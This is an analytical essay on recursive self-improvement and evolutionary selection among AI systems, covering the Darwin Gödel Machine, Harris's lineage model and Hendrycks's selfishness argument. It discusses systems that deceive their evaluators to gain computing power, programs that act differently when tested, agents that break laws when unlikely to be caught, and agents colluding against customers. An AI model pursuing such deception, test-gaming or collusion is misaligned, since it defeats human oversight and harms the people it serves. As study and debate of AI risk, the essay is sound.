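In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. Unlike copying, which preserves a system as it is, designing a successor can change almost anything about the system in a single generation. If AI systems took over most of this design work, they would supply the variation that selection acts on, which now comes mostly from developers.

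### How far AI now builds AI

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents were finishing more of the research tasks its staff give them without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the completion rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from their choosing more suitable tasks. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with the agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs a finished model (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

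Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a different measure, the share of a company's AI research and development that AI performs. Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, adds that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. It reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. These ratings are not ideal evidence because the company's own model was rating its own importance.

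METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Readers can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

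The writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasts of runaway improvement are far ahead of this record. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmarks with companies' internal data on the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. One projection from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours of human work for the best models in September. Naam estimates that this is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's real research tasks, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Some of the tasks researchers give the models may be badly specified or impossible, which would make the 12-minute figure unfairly low, but there would have to be a great many such tasks to explain the whole gap.

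So far, people decide which changes survive, and this matters for the question of selection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) stated that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. But this division of work is shifting. In interviews with the company, OpenAI researchers credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

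None of this is yet a self-sustaining loop. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change. They find that existing studies have not shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known experiment of this kind takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove such things about real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their system works on coding agents as follows:

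1. An archive begins with one simple agent. It consists of a language model and a program that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score improves an agent's chances and a large number of working offspring reduces them, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
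4. The resulting agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and then more if it can do the basics.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The language model's weights stay the same, and only the agent's code evolves. Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on one of the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in existing software, the best agent solved 50% of tasks, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The code changes let agents, among other things, view a few lines of a file at a time and make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

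Most of these gains remained when the underlying model was changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude model used in the SWE-bench run, the original agent code scored 19% and the evolved code 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%. The gains transferred unevenly between benchmarks. Code evolved on SWE-bench roughly doubled the Polyglot score, to 28.9%, but code evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

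Two comparisons show what the design contributes. In the first, the original agent made all the modifications, so the modifier never improved and progress soon tapered off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made every later improvement harder. With the archive, the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored below their own parents and would have been discarded under a rule that kept only immediate improvements.

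Zhang and colleagues controlled the selection in this experiment by choosing the benchmarks and writing the rule for picking parents. The agents could not change either one. The researchers assumed that an agent that does well on coding benchmarks will be good at modifying itself. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify bad behaviour over generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments, monitored the changes, and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

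*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two later systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also modify their own procedure for making modifications. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how parents are chosen. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that it guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole clade is, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score of its own can therefore be a good parent if its descendants do well.

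### Harris's tree of designs

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris has built a general theory around the same idea. Harris replaces the small, random mutations of biology with an infinite tree of possible programs. Each program suggests successors with certain probabilities, each successor does the same, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program.

Humans control how much computing power a program's successors get, though not what the program suggests. That allocation is the program's fitness, *f*. A program with a fitness of 2 turns one unit of computing power into two units running its successors. OpenAI's records include an example from August 2026, when preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led the company to restrict where the model could run. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power devoted to Astra-class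 models fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models gained about 85% of what Astra lost, so a safety restriction on one lineage increased the fitness of the others.

A program's own fitness is a poor predictor of its long-term success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but can only design successors with a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. If each starts with one unit, A's lineage has 3 units after one generation and B's has 1. A's lineage then stays at 3 units, while B's grows by half each generation and passes it in the fourth. By the tenth, B's lineage has about 38 units.

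Harris measures this with the lineage exponent. Let *Z*(*s*) be the size of a program's lineage after *s* generations, starting from one unit. The exponent is

*g* = lim<sub>*s*→∞</sub> *Z*(*s*)<sup>1/*s*</sup>,

which is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation over the very long run. For A it is 1 and for B it is 1.5. (In some trees the average never settles down, and Harris then works with upper and lower limits.) The clade measure in the Huxley-Gödel Machine is a practical relative of this quantity, since both judge a design by what comes after it.

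A descendant can never have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant will produce. If all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's will shrink to a negligible share of the population, however well it is doing now.

### Why fitness need not rise

Harris shows that a process like this need not produce fitter and fitter systems. The simplest case is a tree with a single branch, in which each program designs exactly one successor. If fitness along the branch falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4, the population gets steadily worse at reproducing, and nothing corrects this because there are no alternatives to select among. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and the whole change comes from transmission. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive had much the same weakness.

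A capable system could design a worse successor by mistake, or because the worse design is a step towards a better one, as the two low-scoring ancestors in the SWE-bench run were.

Average fitness converges to a maximum, *f*\*, and nearly all of the population ends up arbitrarily close to it, if two conditions hold. The first is that fitness is bounded, so that no reachable design exceeds the finite value *f*\*. The second, which Harris calls η-locking, is that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, meaning a copy with the same fitness that will only produce further copies.

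To see why, suppose η is 10% and a program with a fitness of 2 appears, but all its new designs have a fitness of 1. After one generation there are 0.2 units of locked copies and 1.8 units of new designs. The locked copies double every generation while the new designs only replace themselves, so the locked copies make up 64% of the total after five generations and 98% after ten. The tree can contain any number of bad designs, as long as each good one leaves a copy that nobody redesigns.

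The guarantee is much weaker if the condition is relaxed so that each program has only a 10% chance of designing something at least as fit as itself, with no locking. The long-run growth factor then can't fall below 10% of *f*\*. If *f*\* is 2, that lower limit is 0.2, and a population at that limit would shrink by 80% each generation. Average fitness may also rise and fall forever.

Locking is not enough if fitness has no upper limit. Each new design that is far fitter than the last can vastly outnumber all the old locked copies, and most of its successors may be useless. Harris constructs a case in which average fitness keeps reaching new highs while nearly 1 − η of the population repeatedly has zero fitness.

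A system can also be very fit without being useful to people. Harris proves that if a system's expected usefulness is bounded and depends smoothly on its fitness, then expected usefulness also converges to its value at maximum fitness, which may be high or low. The result doesn't apply if a single bad system can do unlimited damage, because even a tiny remaining share of bad systems could then outweigh all the good ones.

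### When deceiving the evaluators pays

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real ability and the other from deceiving the people who hand out computing power. The parts evolve independently, so a deceptive system is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under bounded fitness and η-locking, both parts converge to their maximum, because total fitness can reach its maximum only if each part does.

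In a hypothetical example that illustrates the speed and size of the effect, weak systems receive 1 unit of computing power per generation and able systems receive 1.5. Systems that deceive their evaluators receive an extra 0.3. The four combinations of ability and honesty start in equal numbers, and every system copies itself exactly.

| Type | Fitness | Share at start | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
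|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and honest | 1.0 | 25% | 3% | 0.2% | Almost none |
| Weak and deceptive | 1.3 | 25% | 12% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Able and honest | 1.5 | 25% | 24% | 13% | 3% |
| Able and deceptive | 1.8 | 25% | 61% | 83% | 97% |

Ability matters more than deception here, and the evaluators would correctly see that their systems were getting better. They would find it harder to notice that honest systems had fallen from 50% of the population to 3%.

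Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, so that there is no human judge to deceive. This removes the reward for deception, but with the bonus at zero in the example, able systems still take over and half of them are still deceptive. To reduce that share, honest systems need an advantage. If evaluators caught and shut down more than about 17% of deceptive systems each generation, the able and honest type would win.

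Systems can also cheat on objective tests, as Harris acknowledges, like the coding model that printed the expected answers. The benefit of automated scoring is that it doesn't favour skill at misleading people, which is probably more dangerous than the skill at cheating on tests that it can still favour.

The assumption that the parts add together also matters. If ability were worth 10 units and deception still only 0.3, deceptive systems would have an advantage of just 3%, and would take about 23 generations to outnumber equally able honest ones by two to one. Harris's theorem gives the same final result in both cases because it describes the limit of infinitely many generations. Deception might become more advantageous as systems become more able, since a more able system can deceive more convincingly, or less so if the evaluators use equally able systems to check. The model excludes both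 possibilities because it treats the two traits as independent.

Harris lists other omissions. The systems in the model don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another's strategies. They also can't adapt their designs to human actions or to the makeup of the rest of the population. Two branches of the tree can't merge either, which rules out the merged models on Hugging Face and most distillation between rivals. That last omission is serious for present-day AI, because developers copy one another so freely.

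### Whether foresight would end evolution

There is an argument that all of this would stop once the systems became capable enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent with a final goal has a reason to protect that goal from change, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if its future self still wants it. Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. The same reasoning applies to successors, so an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would have a reason not to build a more capable agent that wants something else.

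Such an agent could copy itself exactly and check every copy for errors. Yudkowsky's nanomachine designers could encrypt their instructions for the same purpose. Selection would then have no heritable variation in goals to act on. The first design able to guard its goals would persist unchanged, which would end any drift towards selfishness or deception.

The reasoning is good but depends on several assumptions. The first is that the agent has a goal that extends beyond its own operation. A planning agent like the one at the furniture wholesaler might have a reason to check its successor's goals. The filtered agent has only habits, and a habit such as using an odd file format gives it no reason to inspect the next version.

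The agent must also be able to put its goal into its successor. An exact copy would keep the goal but be no more capable. A more capable successor normally needs new training, which passes traits on unreliably, as the distillation experiments showed. OpenAI acknowledged in its September report that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with aligned systems. An AI designing its own successor would face the same difficulty, and a careful one might refuse to build one. It could still improve its tools and agent code without changing its weights, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, but that would limit its gains.

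An AI system can safely refuse to redesign itself only if it faces no serious competition. Suppose one lineage copies itself exactly and multiplies by 1.5 each generation. A rival lineage of equal size starts with a factor of 1.2, but redesigns itself every generation, raising its factor by 5% each time without checking what happens to its goals. The faithful lineage leads for ten generations but is never twice as large as its rival. The rival overtakes it in the eleventh and is about 120 times as large after 20, leaving the faithful lineage with its goal intact but almost no computing power to pursue it.

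In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that uncontrolled competition could eliminate the kinds of beings that people value, and that under some conditions only global coordination could prevent it. Goal preservation can therefore end selection within a lineage, but selection between lineages continues unless something else stops it, such as one lineage gaining enough power to stop the rest. *The Superintelligent Will* also allows for agents that deliberately change their goals, since a different goal may serve an agent better if others can observe what it wants and treat it accordingly. An AI system whose computing power depends on its evaluators' opinion of its goals would be in that position.

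Harris's model ends in a similar state without any foresight. When fitness is bounded and η-locking holds, locked copies take over the population, so almost every system only duplicates itself. The two accounts differ on which design those systems share. It will be the first design that could protect itself if foresight ends evolution early, but if competition continues, it will be one close to the highest fitness any lineage could reach, including any fitness gained by deceiving people. An early end is better only if the first design is good, because exact copying would preserve its faults along with its goals.

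## Whether selection favours selfish or cooperative AI systems

When lineages of AI systems compete, the fittest ones spread whether or not they treat people well. Hendrycks argues that the fittest will usually be selfish. The argument has three premises:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection can act on it.
2. Competition among companies and militaries weakens the safety measures that might otherwise hold selection back.
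3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. A few careful developers could not prevent this, because others would build less altruistic systems that outcompete theirs.

The evidence for the claim about competition is mostly historical. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by following rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess in a few hours, but its reasons for a move are much harder to understand. Language models then developed abilities that nobody had planned. Hendrycks describes this history as a steady loss of safety properties. The history does show that developers will trade transparency for performance, but Deep Blue was safe largely because it could only play chess. Hendrycks more plausibly forecasts that a company will check its AI's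 work carefully at first, find no mistakes for months, and then stop checking to save money.

### What counts as selfish

"Selfish" here describes behaviour that increases a system's own spread, often at the expense of others, whatever its motive. Hendrycks's example is the male lion that kills a rival's cubs, which makes their mother ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself. Similarly, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AI systems as selfish when they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable ones.

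By this definition, tractors are selfish too, because they spread by taking farmhands' jobs. The definition makes it much easier to show that successful AI will be selfish, but it also makes that conclusion much less alarming. It matters who is harmed, because clients have little reason to stop using an agent that serves them well by exploiting strangers.

Hendrycks's best example is an agent of that sort. Some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs "don't get caught breaking the law". The agents with the looser rule should do better, because they can do everything the others can and also break the law when they are unlikely to be caught.

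Extra options help only an agent that uses them well. If a shortcut gains *g*, the chance of being caught is *p* and the fine is *F*, breaking the law pays when *g* > *pF*. With a gain of $1,000 and a fine of $20,000, it pays only if the chance of being caught is below 5%. An agent that estimates this chance at 2% when it is really 10% will take the shortcut and lose $1,000 on average each time. Clients may also refuse to trust such an agent with their bank details, so a law-abiding agent could win work that the other cannot. But, as with the agents that exaggerate, this depends on whether clients can tell the two apart.

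Evolution produces much cooperation as well as selfishness. Hendrycks accepts this but argues that the usual causes of cooperation would not protect humans from AI.

### Kin selection

An animal can spread its genes by helping relatives that carry the same ones. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours such help when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of sterile worker ants, which pass on shared genes by helping the queen. For full siblings *r* is one half, so giving up one offspring pays if it brings the sibling more than two.

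Hendrycks points out that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another. The paper states Hamilton's inequality the wrong way round, but the conclusion follows from the correct version. If the relatedness (*r*) between AI systems and humans is zero, kin selection does not favour an AI system that reduces its own fitness to help humans, however much they benefit.

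Relatedness in Hamilton's rule, *r*, is relative to the population. It measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random competitor to carry the helper's trait, so *r* between two copies of the same model can be less than 1 even though they are identical. When *r* equals 1, selection should favour any help between them that benefits the recipient more than it sets back the helper. But if every agent in a market ran the same model, helping another copy would give that model no advantage, because it would have no rivals.

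Relatedness also depends on what people copy. Two sales agents may have identical weights but work for rival vendors under different instructions. If vendors copy whichever instructions sell best, selection will favour instructions that make one agent outsell the other.

Agents might also cooperate with their copies because they conclude that doing so benefits them. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. But a player who is certain that the other will make the same choice can expect 3 points from cooperating and only 1 from defecting.

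In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play this game and gave them a score for how similar the two players were. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from never cooperating at a score of 0% to always cooperating once the score reached 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.

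The models' written reasoning was mainly about their own payoff and seldom about the welfare of both players, so their cooperation looks like self-interested calculation rather than attachment to similar models. This cooperation could still exclude people, since a person would presumably get a low similarity score. The effect is also easy to fake, because Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. Kundu and colleagues found cooperation much harder with more than two players, which is the usual situation in a market.

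### Reciprocity

Unrelated individuals may cooperate if they expect the favour to be returned. Suppose that in each round two partners can help each other, at a cost of *c* to the helper and a benefit of *b* to the recipient, and that the chance of another round is always *w*. Two partners who return favours each gain (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) on average over the whole relationship. A cheat who accepts help once and then gets no more gains *b*. Returning favours therefore does better when

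*wb* > *c*.

This is direct reciprocity. In indirect reciprocity, people help those with a reputation for helping others. The condition becomes *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance of knowing the other party's reputation. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* explains that reputation matters more in large populations, where nobody can keep track of their past dealings with everyone.

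Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity may work while AI systems are about as capable as people, but argues that humans would later have little to offer. AI systems would then treat us much as we treat ravens, with which we rarely cooperate. In the rule, *b* would fall below *c*, so neither reputation nor a long relationship could make cooperation worthwhile.

The logic is sound, but *b* depends on what people control as well as on how clever they are. People own the data centres, pay the bills and can cancel contracts. An agent that costs $1,000 a month to run needs customers, even if it is better than all of them at everything. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore requires AI systems to get their income and hardware without people, which is a stronger condition than being more capable than people.

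The evidence on reciprocity between AI agents is fairly encouraging. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so they could rely only on reputation. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed increasingly intricate ways of punishing freeloaders and ended up richest. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents added little to their strategies from one generation to the next, and GPT-4o agents became more distrustful.

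Newer models can also cooperate under selection. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four of them write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Populations of 12 agents then evolved, with higher earners more likely to be copied, until only one type was left. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggressive agents won between 2% and 27% of the time, less than the 33% expected by chance.

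Errors made cooperation harder. When the simulation reversed 10% of moves at random, aggressive agents won 14% to 40% of the time. With the same error rate and eight of the 12 agents aggressive at the start, they won 52% to 77% of the time, compared with 67% expected by chance. The errors mostly removed the cooperators' advantage and did not give the aggressive agents much of an advantage.

Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, so *w* was close to 1 and conditions were nearly ideal for reciprocity. Asking the models to criticise and revise their own strategies narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative payoffs for all four. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), which introduced the method, found the same with older models. Better reasoning may therefore help aggressive agents catch up with cooperative ones.

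Cooperation between AI agents is not always good for people. Two sales agents that keep prices high and trust each other not to undercut are cooperating at their customers' expense. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that we would not want agents to collude against humans.

### Group selection

Cheats can do better than cooperators within every group and still decline overall, if groups with many cooperators grow and split faster. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, whose five mechanisms of cooperation *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* applies to tumours, derived an approximate condition for this:

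*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*,

where *n* is the largest size a group can reach and *m* is the number of groups. With ten groups of up to ten members, the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. With ten groups of up to 100, it has to be more than 11 times the cost.

Hendrycks argues that even if group selection worked on AI, it would favour AI-only groups, unless humans added something to a mixed group. Group selection would also make competition between groups fiercer. Chimpanzees, for example, are kind to their own troop and merciless to others.

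*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which users see how much other people's agents earn and copy the successful ones. In large groups, selfish agents came to dominate in all three games tested, and everyone ended up worse off. In groups of four, competition between groups preserved some cooperation in two of the games, one about paying into a common fund and one about sharing a limited resource. This fits Nowak's condition, in which small groups favour cooperation. The simulations leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, both of which would slow the copying.

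People still controlled the agents in this scenario. Each user chose the agent that earned them the most, and the agents were selfish on their users' behalf. Such selection could greatly damage a shared resource even if every agent obeys its owner.

There is some evidence that AI agents favour their own group. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, found that agents did so consistently when given only minimal cues about who belonged to it. The bias still applied to humans when the agents were unsure whether they were dealing with one. Group selection probably did not cause this bias, since these models have not been through it. They more likely learned it from human writing, though selection could still strengthen it.

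### Moral reasoning

More intelligent AI systems might also work out for themselves that they should treat people well. Hendrycks replies that this requires three things: it must be possible to discover moral truths by reasoning, those truths must be good for humans, and AI systems must choose to act on them. Even if each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true would be only about 51%.

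An AI system with the goal of maximising total pleasure might replace humans with digital minds that use less space and energy. One that followed Kant's ethics would not lie to people or kill them, but it might not try to help them flourish.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects intelligence to bring morality automatically. But developers can already train a model to act morally, so the question for selection is whether moral behaviour lowers fitness.

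*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) tested this with language-model agents that had different moral dispositions and needed food to survive and raise offspring. Selfish agents did badly in every setting, and some attacked one another pre-emptively when food was scarce. Agents that cared about a wider circle of others generally did better, but those others could share food and return favours. The result is little evidence of how agents would fare if they cared for beings that have nothing to give back, which is the position Hendrycks expects humans to be in.

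Competition probably contributed little to how cooperative today's models are. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) simulated selection and found that players who always defect became more common as the stakes rose, in all 80 combinations of settings. Among the language models as a whole, this strategy became less common as the stakes rose, mainly because of GPT and Grok. The models' behaviour evidently comes from training, and it might not last if payoffs began to determine which models people copy.

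### What has evolved among programs

Researchers have studied selection among self-copying programs directly for more than thirty years. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray seeded a simulated computer called Tierra with a handwritten program that copied itself. The copies mutated and competed for memory and processor time. Some soon evolved into parasites, which reproduced by exploiting other programs. This supports Hendrycks's argument, because nobody had rewarded exploitation. But *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that symbiosis also appeared.

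Self-copying programs can arise without being designed. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a digital "soup" with about 131,000 programs of 64 random characters each. The system repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result, and split it in two again, without scoring the programs. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs became established within 16,000 rounds. They have not yet appeared in a soup based on SUBLEQ, another very simple language, although they can be written in that language.

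Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, later separated the appearance of a replicator from its spread. The soup went through about 5 million programs on average before the first replicator appeared. Finding one by generating programs at random took 29 million programs, but only 450,000 when about half of the characters were working instructions. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to discover replicators, but replicators cannot take over without it.

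A July 2026 study from the same Google team, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), divided about 524,000 random programs among 32 regions, each with its own mathematical formula for the programs to calculate. A program that gave the right answers had a 100% chance of being allowed to interact, minus a deduction for running time, while a program that failed had a 30% chance.

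The earliest replicators used all 32 bytes of their code for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could solve formulas, so fewer formulas were solved. More compact replicators later took over, and these had room for both copying and solving formulas. Copying and usefulness, which had conflicted at first, came to support each other. When the researchers handled the copying themselves, the programs solved more of the harder formulas.

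In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently during the test. Their input was almost always a number above zero in the test, but always zero when they interacted. These programs stopped early only when the number was above zero, which saved running time in the test and left them free to copy themselves afterwards. A 32-byte program cannot intend to deceive, so a program can distinguish a test from real use without that intention.

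In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) added an instruction that let a program steal energy from its partner, though a fifth of what it took was lost. Each program also received energy every round and spent some on every step. Stealing stayed rare even when partners met at random and could not remember one another. A simplified model suggests that thieves take over if the partners' energy after an encounter decides which of them is copied, but die out if their energy beforehand decides. When the timing of this comparison could also evolve, cooperators won as long as mutual theft did not increase the total energy.

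"Cooperation" here means only that a program does not steal. The cooperative programs preserved the energy supply, but they still reproduced by writing themselves over their partners. This gives little reason to expect that AI systems will evolve to cooperate with humans.

### Agents that can go bankrupt

None of these programs had customers. In Tierra, processor time was free, and in the July soup even useless programs got almost a third of the opportunities. The experiment closest to a market where humans still pay is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), in which agents sold answers to hard multiplication and subtraction problems.

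Each market had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each mistake. In another, they instead paid 1 unit for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent took its place, with instructions that a language model had adapted from those of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third version without money, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. The table shows averages over ten runs.

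| Rule | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. An average agent lost roughly 215 units a round under the fines and 209 under the token charge, so it would go bankrupt in the fifth round in either market. The token charge did not reward wrong answers, but agents that worked through the problem wrote more, were charged more, and went bankrupt sooner. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". No agent had information about how it was paid or that it could fail, so none could have been scheming.

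Accuracy also rose under random replacement, perhaps because the model rewriting the instructions tended to make them more careful. The increase could be due to chance, but it suggests that selection in the token market may have opposed a helpful bias in copying.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare the quick, useless agents to the selfish ones Hendrycks describes. The quick agents kept their costs down at the buyer's expense, much as the sales models in *Moloch's Bargain* began inventing details when trained to win customers. But the buyer in this market always paid in full for wrong answers. Some real buyers do the same, such as a company that commissions reports nobody checks. A market where buyers can check the work is more like the one with fines, where selection made the agents more useful.

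The experiment did not test buyers who care about both cost and accuracy, as real buyers usually do. If both rules had applied, agents like the final ones in the market with fines would have lost about 373 units a round, and agents like those in the token market about 510. The accurate agents from the market with fines would have lasted longer, but at 100 units an answer both kinds would have gone bankrupt. Buyers would have had to pay about 473 units an answer to keep the accurate agents in business.

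## Who controls reproduction: breeding compared with evolution in the wild

In the simulated market where agents could go bankrupt, the same starting agents became accurate or useless depending on the rule the researchers set. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks gives too little weight to who sets the rules. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, then expects it to produce selfishness because evolution has done so in much of the living world. But Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which inherited differences affect reproduction, while the evidence about selfishness comes mainly from blind selection, where nobody chooses who reproduces. Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it matters little in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is decisive for predicting which traits will evolve.

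Their main example is the dog. People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. When dogs attacked humans, people killed them or kept them from breeding. Dogs vary in temperament, inherit it and leave different numbers of puppies, so this breeding counts as natural selection in Lewontin's sense, yet it has produced roughly the opposite of selfishness. The usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction. House cats only partly meet it, since most choose their own mates. By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed with other models.

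Domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that an army could breed AI systems for lethality while controlling every copy. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks writes that tamed AI would serve humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine".

This criticism defeats the step from "selection acts on AI" to "AI will be selfish", but not Hendrycks's other claim, that competition will push the breeders into bad choices. Boudry and Friederich answer that claim with historical examples. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they distrust. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power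 also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, because it has so many uses and its engineers understand it less well. Another difference seems at least as important. Airline passengers are themselves at risk if the plane crashes, whereas a company that buys an AI system may not be among the people it harms.

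### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their article on evolvable AI in PNAS in April 2026. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes breeder scenarios, where humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises from open environments and control erodes. Boudry and Friederich make a similar distinction between domestication and going feral.

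The three scientists nevertheless find the comparison with domestic animals falsely reassuring. Farmers selected for traits such as the taste of milk or the size of a corn stalk, which did not affect their control over the animal or plant. Developers select AI for intelligence, and humans control other species largely because they are more intelligent. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their argument that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but breeding AI for intelligence will make it better at deceiving people and more likely to escape.

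In a reply also published in Quillette in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry points to chess programs. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. In Boudry's view, a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to be programmed or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection, and doesn't simply come with intelligence.

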